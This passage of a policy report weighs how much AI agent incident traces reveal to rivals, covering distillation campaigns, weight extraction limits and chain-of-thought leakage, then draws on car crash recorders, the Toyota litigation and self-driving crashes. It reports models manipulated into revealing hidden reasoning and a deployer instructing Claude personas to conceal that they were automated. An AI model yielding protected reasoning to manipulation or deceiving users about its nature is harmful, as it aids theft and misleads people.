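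OpenAI and Google changed their services after the 2024 work to block the attack or make it more expensive. Research has continued, but it has not made text traces more dangerous:

- The original attack recovered scores only relative to one another. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes a way to recover the missing common offset as well, but the service must still expose a bias control.
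- *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to extract the parameters of a deep network. Several stages needed information that outputs do not provide, including the true weights of earlier layers.
- *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how an attacker could recover the weights of attention, a central component of transformers, in a simplified setting that its impact statement describes as having no immediate implications.
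- *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker can efficiently learn any language model with a certain simple structure, called low rank, by querying it.

All of this work assumes an attacker who can keep questioning the model, and a reader of an incident record can't.

### How much information can a trace hold?

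Someone may invent a better attack, so a limit that holds for every attack is useful. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of n tokens, so a text of that length can carry at most n × log2(V) bits of information, about the weights or anything else.

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17.6 bits, so a trace of 100,000 tokens carries at most 1.76 million bits, or about 220 kilobytes. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, it takes up one terabyte, about 4.5 million times as much. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve that ratio. No method could work out an arbitrary set of weights of that size from the trace alone, because a vast number of different sets would fit the same text.

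The limit is less reassuring for a large investigation. METR and Redwood Research received roughly 1,300 transcripts. If we assume each had 5 million tokens, the collection would have 6.5 billion tokens and could carry at most about 14 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the assumed model.

These figures are upper limits, and the real leakage is much lower. The calculation treats every token as equally likely, but most text is predictable. If a rival's own model could predict the trace well enough that each token carried only 2 bits of new information, the 220 kilobytes would fall to 25. Much of what remained would be about the employee's request, the files the agent read and the database's replies, which the model did not write. Some would reflect the random choice among likely tokens. The rest would depend on billions of weights at once, and nobody knows how to work backwards from such text to their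 individual values.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. This is the largest known collection of model outputs. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, the text could in theory carry about 665 gigabytes, or two-thirds of the assumed model. But Anthropic accuses Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities, which does not require recovering any of its weights.

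A text could approach the ceiling if someone deliberately encoded the weights in it, but the result would look like gibberish, and an ordinary review should catch it.

### Copying abilities without the weights

In distillation, a company sends many tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the weights of a weaker model, the student, to make each token of those answers more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever scored well. The teacher can also score these attempts (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The student's weights need not resemble the teacher's, and the two models can have different architectures.

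An agent's trace shows an attempt at a task step by step, so it is suitable material for copying the model. It is unclear how many traces a rival would need.

Companies that distill models on a large scale collect very many exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report described newer campaigns.

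| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

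Google has reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

These numbers measure how much the companies took, which may be far more than they needed. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Two academic results from 2025 suggest that the minimum can be very low. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues got similarly strong results with about 800 examples.

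Ye and colleagues argue that the small sets worked because the student model had already learned the mathematics in its original training, and the examples taught it to apply this knowledge in long, careful reasoning. If so, a thousand examples can transfer a way of working but can't supply knowledge that the student lacks. Both teams mainly tested their models on questions with short answers that are easy to check, so their results don't show that a thousand traces could teach a model to carry out long tasks with tools.

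Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and training on a random 1,000 gave noticeably worse results. Nobody selects incident traces for their teaching value, and many record mistakes, so a small set is less useful than the 2025 results might suggest, although a rival could discard the bad steps.

But there is a market for unselected logs. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct, from saved transcripts, the software environments developers had been working in. A rival could likewise turn an incident trace into an exercise for its own agent that includes the two similarly named databases.

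### Is the exact reasoning worth more than a summary?

A developer that offers investigators a summary instead of the chain of thought presumably believes that the exact text is more useful to a rival. Anthropic tested this on programming. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The report does not give the number of training examples, so a court can't use the result to estimate how many traces a rival would need to get that advantage.

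OpenAI found a similar difference in coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the company's student models learned more from exact traces than from high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

Independent work partly conflicts with this. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test defences too early, immediately after the student model has learned from the teacher's text, whereas a real attacker would continue training it with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, data that anyone could easily get from current commercial services improved the student's reasoning as much as data from attacks that extract the full hidden text. They conclude that a defence probably fails if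 it lets an attacker reconstruct the reasoning even approximately.

The results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments may have used different amounts of reinforcement learning (O'Shei describes OpenAI's as "lightweight") and summaries with different levels of detail. The commercial results also come from companies with an interest in restricting access to their models' reasoning. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, the developer has a weaker case for withholding the exact text, because a rival can get most of the benefit as a paying customer. Summaries would also be a poor compromise, because a detailed summary would give a rival much of what it wants while the investigator would lose the model's own words.

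However, developers are limiting what paying customers can extract from their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to O'Shei, OpenAI reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. As such defences improve, a leaked chain of thought gives a rival more information that it couldn't get as a paying customer.

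O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning hurts customers, who pay for it and often see in it the first sign that an agent is going wrong. In the bookshop's case, an employee who could read the reasoning might have stopped the deletion.

Encryption reduces this danger but does not remove it. When Claude answers, its service returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the service look up the hidden reasoning in later requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from altering the messages that precede the reasoning, a common way of getting Claude to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that also extracted protected reasoning by manipulating the model, without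 breaking the encryption. A customer who keeps encrypted reasoning as evidence should therefore guard it almost as carefully as the text itself.

### One trace and 1,300 transcripts

None of these experiments used incident traces, so any estimate of how many traces a rival would need is a guess. But the bookshop's trace is a single example, and even the most efficient experiments needed hundreds of carefully chosen ones. A rival that wanted Claude's or GPT's skill at managing databases could buy far more relevant material than the bookshop's trace provides.

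The July transcripts are a harder case. There are only 1,300 of them, but an agent's transcript can contain hundreds or thousands of exchanges, each usually one request and one reply. On the same assumptions as before, the transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, and the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would contain 32 billion. OpenAI would then have given the two research organisations about a fifth as much text as those three laboratories took. The transcripts also include raw reasoning that no customer could have bought. Some of the text may be repetitive, because many agents worked on similar tasks.

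Those transcripts are also valuable for their subject matter. Anthropic reports that Zhipu built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and sent them to another American company's leading model to collect its solutions. Transcripts of agents breaking into real systems would provide similar material without that work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, has a section on protecting exact reasoning for cyber safety, and that concern is reasonable here. It justifies tight control over who holds the collection, but not a refusal to let an investigator read it under supervision.

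Sokhansanj doubts that distillation contributes as much as developers fear. He noted in July 2026 that DeepSeek had made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but had some of China's strongest models. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks weakens that example, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained from them.

He also thinks that ordinary distillation is unlikely to count as trade-secret theft, but that taking full nonpublic reasoning chains, agent traces or token-level probabilities would be different. In July he saw no evidence that distillers were getting this material, but by September Anthropic was reporting that several had extracted its models' reasoning. His distinction helps developers when an incident record contains hidden reasoning, but not when it contains only what the customer already saw.

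### Methods that fit in a sentence

Counting bits doesn't help with methods, because a valuable technique can be described in a few sentences. For example, when Muennighoff and colleagues' model was about to stop reasoning too early, their software removed the marker that ended the reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model then continued and often corrected itself, and its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 50% to 57%. They published the technique, but if they had kept it secret, a specialist could have guessed it from a few traces in which "Wait" kept appearing just where the model was about to finish.

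That technique belongs to the scaffold. A trace could also reveal other scaffold methods, such as how an agent divides a task among helpers, when it switches to a cheaper model, and what it keeps when a conversation grows too long. Competitors want this kind of information. Anthropic says MiniMax's campaign targeted tool use and orchestration (coordinating several tools or agents).

System prompts can also reveal a deployer's methods. Anthropic describes a company that used Claude to run thousands of invented people on dating apps. In the system prompt, the company instructed them to take users through a fixed sequence of conversational stages and never to disclose that they were automated. An investigator could quote the instruction to conceal the automation as evidence of deception without revealing the sequence, which was part of how the business worked.

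Requests to an agent can reveal the user's methods, which matters when the user is an AI developer. Anthropic could tell from its rivals' traffic that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu was using it to clean reasoning transcripts, score training data and write tasks. If an agent caused an incident while doing research inside OpenAI or Anthropic, the researchers' instructions could be the most sensitive part of the trace.

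Remarks about training leak the most information in the fewest words. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the recipe for its R1-Zero model, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a required format, without first studying worked examples. Many laboratories had been trying to produce such reasoning and would have learned a lot from that one-sentence description. A chain of thought could contain a similar hint, such as a comment that the grader checks only whether the tests pass. Models' comments about their own training aren't reliable, though, so a rival would have to treat them as clues. A limit on quoting reasoning, like the one in METR's report on the July incident, reduces this kind of leak.

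Sometimes the same sentence is both evidence and a trade secret. Suppose the developer's change log records that its latest update rewarded the agent for finishing tasks without asking the user questions. That would largely explain why the agent deleted the orders without checking. A competitor who read it would also learn how the developer trains its agents, and that this reward has a dangerous side effect. Redacting the secret would remove the explanation too, so the court can only control who reads the sentence, or have an expert report the finding in more general terms.

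### The risk in each layer

The risk depends on the layer and what the rival wants from it. The ratings below compare what a leaked record would reveal with what a paying customer could already learn.

| Layer | Copying weights | Copying abilities | Learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and their effects | Negligible | Negligible for a released model; depends on volume for an unreleased one | Usually negligible |
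| Inputs and permissions | Negligible | Depends on volume, since a rival can reuse the tasks | Negligible for the bookshop; real if the user is an AI developer |
| System prompt and scaffold | Negligible | Small | Real, but often confined to passages that an investigator does not need |
| Chain of thought | Negligible if the file has no complete scores | Depends on volume | Real but occasional |
| Training records | Negligible, unless they include saved copies of the model | Real, because a rival could train on the same data | Real |
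| Weights | Complete | Complete | Partial, since weights do not include the training recipe |

Once the developer has removed complete scores, a rival can't recover the weights from the upper four layers, which are the trace and the software around it. A court can reduce the risk of a rival copying the model's abilities by limiting how many traces leave the developer's control. That limit doesn't protect the developer's methods, so for those a court has to look at individual passages and decide who may read them.

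## What do car crash recorders reveal about the maker's software?

Carmakers keep their cars' software secret, but nearly every new car sold in the United States keeps a crash record that outsiders can read without asking the maker. The record is a short set of measurements from just before and during a crash. The device or function that stores it is called an event data recorder, and it is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags.

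### From trigger to printout

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued the US rules for crash recorders in 2006 as Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. While the car is running, the recorder continually replaces the oldest readings in its temporary memory with the latest ones, so an uneventful trip leaves no record.

Under the rule (NHTSA, 2011), the recorder must save its readings when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. A crash can cut off the main battery, so a capacitor supplies the power to finish copying the readings into permanent memory (NHTSA, *Event Data Recorders*, 2024). If a front airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the record so that later events can't overwrite it. It may overwrite the records of milder events.

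Every recorder must store the same 15 items, including the car's speed, how far the driver pressed the accelerator, whether the brake was on, whether the driver wore a seat belt, how sharply the impact changed the car's speed and when the front airbags fired. If makers choose to record steering, engine speed or anti-lock brake activity, a second list sets the format. The rule's definition of event data leaves out sound and video.

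An investigator reads the record by connecting a special tool to the car or the recorder and copying the data, which leaves the original intact. The maker must ensure, "by licensing agreement or other means", that such a tool is on sale within 90 days of the model's first sale. FindLaw's *Data retrieval tools* (2025) gives the same wording, and the latest amendments do not change it. A maker can therefore keep its storage format private as long as someone sells a tool that decodes it. Before this duty took effect in 2012, access could depend on whether the maker chose to help. In early 2010, Toyota said that only one laptop in the country could read its recorders.

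### Twenty seconds instead of five

The original rule required 5 seconds of readings before the crash, taken twice a second. In 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for speed, accelerator and brake, and for four optional items such as steering. A Virginia Tech study had found that 5-second recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where a car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of the cases studied.

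The change was due in September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it. A quarter of each large maker's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small makers.

Carmakers and their suppliers objected to the longer window mainly because it would require more memory, backup power, testing and money. General Motors thought 8 seconds was enough, and two industry bodies raised drivers' privacy. None of these objections is about the secrecy of the control software, which is unsurprising given how little the record contains. Twenty seconds of the three compulsory readings comes to 603 numbers, or roughly 600 bytes. They cover the driver's actions and the car's motion, and a rival could get similar numbers by buying the car and fitting instruments to it. The record includes no control code and none of the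 software's intermediate calculations.

One weakness of the rule is that it applies only to cars whose makers choose to install a recorder. NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant recorder, but a trade group warned that some makers might switch theirs off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA dismissed that worry in 2024, but in 2026 gave it as a reason for the delay. A regulator that demanded fuller logs from AI agents would face the same threat if logging were optional.

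### Who may read the record

Part 563 settles what the recorder stores, and the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 settles who controls it. The act, which is part of U.S. Congress' *Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act* (2015), makes the data the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Anyone else needs one of five grounds for access:

- a court or an administrative authority authorises it;
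- the owner or lessee consents;
- federal safety investigators need it and do not disclose who the owner is;
- emergency medical services need it to respond to the crash;
- traffic safety researchers use it without identifying the owner or the car.

The carmaker needs its own legal basis to read the crash record, and it can't stop the car's owner from giving the record to a lawyer or an insurer. The bookshop has no comparable right to its agent's trace. Its access depends on its contracts with the deployer and the database host, and on whatever a court will order.

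European rules are stricter than American ones about both installing recorders and using their data. Recorders became compulsory for new types of cars and vans in July 2022 and for all new cars and vans in July 2024, under UN Regulation No. 160, which lists 23 compulsory pre-crash data items. EU law requires that the data not identify the individual car or its owner, and it lets national authorities receive the data only for accident research and analysis, including the approval of vehicle types. A European driver who wants to use the record to prove the maker was at fault therefore has a less obvious way to get it than an American driver.

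A second kind of recorder deals with cars that can drive themselves for part of a trip. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This system notes the time whenever the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the driver overrides it. With those entries an investigator can tell whether the person or the system was in control. US recorders do not have to store this. In 2026 NHTSA declined to adopt a technical standard for such systems because its proposal had not covered them, and said it would treat them separately from crash recorders. (Makers of automated driving systems keep far more detailed logs of their own.)

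The equivalent for the bookshop would be an entry of a few bytes recording whether the employee or the agent issued the delete command, and whether anyone approved it. The entry would reveal nothing about how the model works.

### What three readings can exclude

Suppose a car speeds up in a car park and hits a wall, and the driver insists she was braking. If the sensors worked, speed, brake and accelerator readings narrow down the explanations as follows.

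| Speed | Brake | Accelerator | Excluded | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Off | Fully pressed | The driver was braking | She pressed the wrong pedal; a floor mat held the accelerator down |
| Rising | Off | Not pressed | The driver was pressing the accelerator | A jammed throttle, an electrical fault, a software error, a steep slope |
| Rising | On | Not pressed | The driver never touched the brake | The engine overpowered the brakes; the brakes failed; she pressed too lightly |
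| Rising | On | Fully pressed | The driver used only one pedal, and nothing held the other down | She pressed both; a mat held the accelerator while she braked |

The condition about the sensors matters because a faulty pedal sensor that reported full pressure would produce the first row even if the driver's foot was off the accelerator. The brake entry is only on or off, so a foot resting on the pedal can look the same as a hard stop. The readings are also not synchronised. An entry for one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, so the fourth row could also describe a driver who moved quickly from one pedal to the other.

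Even so, without access to the maker's code, the first row can settle a dispute about what the driver did. The second row clears the driver, but it can't distinguish a mechanical fault from a software error.

### The Toyota dispute

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with pedal sensors that send signals to the engine computer, whose software controls how far a motor opens the valve. In 2009 and 2010, amid a surge of complaints about cars that sped up on their own, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick. Many owners also suspected the software.

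NHTSA began collecting data from Toyota's recorders in March 2010. By August it had read 58 of them, and 35 showed no braking, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. NHTSA says the recorder data helped find the cause of crashes and support the recalls.

The data could not settle whether the software was at fault, as some owners claimed, because nothing in them showed why a throttle had opened. They did not directly show the throttle's position either. Part 563 has an entry called "engine throttle, percent full", but NHTSA defines it as the acceleration the driver requested, measured at the pedal. Toyota's recorders, which were older than the rule's deadline, also stored a pedal reading. NHTSA acknowledges that the pedal and the valve do not always correspond in a car with an electronic throttle. A software error that opened the valve by itself would cause such a mismatch.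 A recorder that also stored the valve's position would have shown the mismatch but not its cause.

NHTSA therefore asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers read more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, according to Lexus Enthusiast (2011), a fan site, and the investigators tested whether electromagnetic radiation would make cars accelerate. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes the system function by function, with diagrams, hypothetical faults and test results. In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

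NASA's conclusion was more guarded than the headlines. Its engineers described two ways the throttle could in theory open wide without leaving an error code: a pair of faults in the pedal sensors, or a software malfunction in the main processor. They found no evidence that either had happened on the road, but cautioned that they could not realistically prove such a complex system would never fail, and that the lack of evidence did not vindicate it. Toyota went further, saying in a statement reported by WardsAuto that the system's design and testing ensured that real-world acceleration without a command "cannot occur".

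Outsiders could hardly check either position because NHTSA blacked out parts of NASA's report to protect Toyota's confidential information. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. The lawsuits soon gave this complaint some support.

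### The code in the guarded room

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control and hit an embankment. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued. Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialised in software built into machines. He and a team of experts had already spent many months examining Toyota's source code for other lawsuits over unintended acceleration.

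The experts could read Toyota's code only under a protective order, in a guarded room, on computers with no internet connection. They could not bring in phones. Barr's full report, hundreds of pages long, stayed confidential. In open court he called the most important part of the program "Task X" because its real name was secret.

Barr testified that Task X's jobs included calculating how far to open the throttle and running many of the safety checks. A single flipped bit in memory could stop the task. The throttle could then stay open after the driver released the accelerator, and the checks meant to catch the problem might stop too. A separate mechanism was supposed to detect when the software hung, but it could miss the failure of a single task. The experts deliberately caused this fault in real cars and showed that the driver could lose control of the engine's speed. Barr concluded that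 the code was defective and of unreasonably poor quality, and that its failures were a cause of unintended acceleration.

Barr also said that NASA had worked from incomplete information. NASA had understood that the Camry's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr concluded that it could not. His team also read code that NASA had not examined, from a second chip that monitored the main processor. If he was right, NASA's reassurance depended partly on a false description of the hardware. This is a strong argument for letting investigators inspect a system themselves, because a review based on the maker's account can repeat the maker's mistakes.

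Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash, arguing that the driver, Bookout, had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and realised too late. It also pointed out that nobody had shown that the fault had occurred in her car. This objection is strong because the experts had triggered the fault themselves, and restarting the car clears the memory, so a dead task leaves no lasting trace. The plaintiffs had to combine the code review with evidence from the road, including long skid marks that suggested she had been braking.

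On 24 October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs. It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could consider punitive damages. The verdict means that the jurors thought a software defect was the more likely cause. It isn't engineering proof that a flipped bit caused the crash, and no US regulator has reversed the 2011 conclusion.

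The plaintiffs were able to present a detailed theory of how the software failed without publishing the software. The jurors heard what Task X did, why it might stop and what would follow, but a competitor in the courtroom would have learned much less than the experts knew. Developing the theory, however, required a team of specialists to spend well over a year with the code.

### What carries over to agents

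Regulators kept crash evidence separate from trade secrets by deciding in advance which inputs and outputs every maker must record, defining them publicly, and leaving out the software that turns the inputs into outputs. A similar list for agents could include each tool call with its time and result, the credentials the agent used, any approval it received, and the versions of the model and scaffold that were running. The bookshop could then establish what happened without a dispute over trade secrets, much as the owner of a crashed car can.

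Such a list works only if everyone agrees on what its entries mean. Speed in kilometres per hour means the same thing in every car, and Part 563 sets the range, accuracy and resolution of each reading, yet an entry with "throttle" in its name turned out to describe the accelerator pedal. Entries for agents would be harder to define. "Approval" might mean that an employee clicked a button for this command, or that a manager ticked a box months earlier allowing the agent to run any command. The list would also need revising. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told NHTSA that Part 563 already lacks data needed to understand crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems.

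It is also harder to decide when an agent's recorder should save its data. A sudden change of speed triggers a car's recorder, but the bookshop's deletion was a valid command that the database carried out correctly, so it gave no comparable signal. A recorder for agents would have to keep everything for some weeks or save the trace whenever the agent did something hard to undo, such as deleting a database. It would also have to cover much more than the previous 20 seconds, since the agent may have confused the two names hours before it acted on the mistake.

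Crash investigators can also use physics to check a recorder's readings. A car of known weight on a dry road can slow down only so fast, so skid marks and damage can confirm or contradict them. No such law links the files an agent reads to the command it issues, and the same instructions can lead to different actions on different runs. A short list of readings will therefore rule out fewer explanations for an agent than for a car, unless it includes the text the agent received, which can run to thousands of words.

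When the list does not rule out a software fault, a few experts can be allowed to read the code under guard, as in the Toyota litigation. That would suit an agent's scaffold, where an expert could find a missing confirmation step much as Barr found Task X. It would help far less with the model itself, because the weights contain no readable rule for when to delete a database. An expert would have to run the model to learn anything useful about its behaviour.

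## What was disclosed after crashes of self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are a closer precedent for AI agents than Toyota's engine software, because their software learned from examples to recognise vehicles and people. Their makers have also claimed secrecy for much of what outsiders wanted to see.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo equipped with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system.

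Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the data its automated driving system recorded during the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads. It also supplied a playback of the sensor readings at investigators' request. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system perceived and did.

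| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere | Kept going |
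| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | No new label | No new prediction | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

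The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

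Under a second rule, the system waited one second before reacting to a sudden hazard and left the operator to intervene, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not warn her when the second began. If a crash was still unavoidable afterwards, the system would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

The published figures are detailed enough to check which rule mattered more. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but had to build up to that gradually, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. The car was roughly 50 metres away when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency. If the system had kept Herzberg's earlier positions and worked out where she was heading, it could have stopped in time within its own limits, provided the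 brakes responded at once.

The investigators could identify a design fault without examining the learned part of the system. Labels from learned software will sometimes be wrong, and Uber's engineers had built a planner that discarded an object's past positions each time its label changed. In the bookshop's case, the equivalent would be a scaffold that lost the employee's instructions whenever the agent switched databases. The timeline does not show why Uber's software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, and finding out might have required examining the learned part.

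Video from a camera facing the operator showed a different failure, her inattention to the road. Six seconds before the impact, she began looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about 1 second before it. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

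Neither record could show why Uber had relied on one distracted person, so investigators needed company records and interviews. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

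The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but its causal findings distinguish the roles of the software, the operator and the company as clearly as most judges would need.

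Volvo's own control units had recorded some of the same measurements as Uber's system, and investigators confirmed that the two sets of data agreed on how the car had moved. No second recorder could confirm the labels, so the NTSB depended on Uber for those.

None of this required Uber to publish its model. A rival could learn from the report that discarding an object's history is a bad idea, and knowledge of what fails can be a trade secret. But the lesson was worth little by then, because Uber had changed both the tracking rule and the braking rule. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. A test like this could confirm a cause, but Uber ran it on its own system.

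### The video that regulators did not see

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then began to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024).

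Cruise had a video of all this by the next day, when it briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office, but its staff did not mention the dragging. According to Luu's notes on the later inquiry, the DMV said that the video it saw ended before the dragging and that it learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

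Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, they found that the company had shown regulators, or tried to show them, a 45-second video that included the dragging, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those briefings. Internet trouble had interrupted the video in most of the meetings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

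Cruise's written reports caused it more trouble than the briefings. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise blamed a bad connection for the problems with showing the video in its briefings, and did not cite trade secrecy. The video showed the taxi starting to move again with a person underneath, which was enough to direct investigators to the software that classified the collision. Regulators could have avoided the dispute by asking for the file, because they could then have watched the video themselves, whatever Cruise's staff played or mentioned.

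### Waymo's permit file

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, did claim trade secrecy. In 2021 it gave California's DMV detailed answers about its cars to get a permit to operate them. That October, somebody requested the file under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted version, and when the requester objected, it agreed to release some of the hidden passages. The DMV said it would release the rest unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued in January 2022.

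Waymo said the remaining passages showed how its cars carried out basic driving tasks, how they interacted with support staff, and how the company applied what it had learned over the years. The passages also described crashes, according to the trade publication Techwire. Waymo argued that releasing them would show competitors how its cars were designed and how they operated.

The Sacramento County Superior Court, in its *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022), granted Waymo a preliminary injunction. The judge relied on Waymo's detailed declarations and saw no evidence that the passages concealed fraud. But the DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared. The order therefore shows how easily a company can win a secrecy claim when it faces no opponent, and is poor evidence that competitors would have gained anything, particularly from the descriptions of crashes.

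The DMV already had the full text and could judge the application, but secrecy kept the public from checking that judgment.

### Blacked-out crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars and of cars with driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person remains responsible. A driver-assistance crash must be reported if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to hide some entries as confidential business information.

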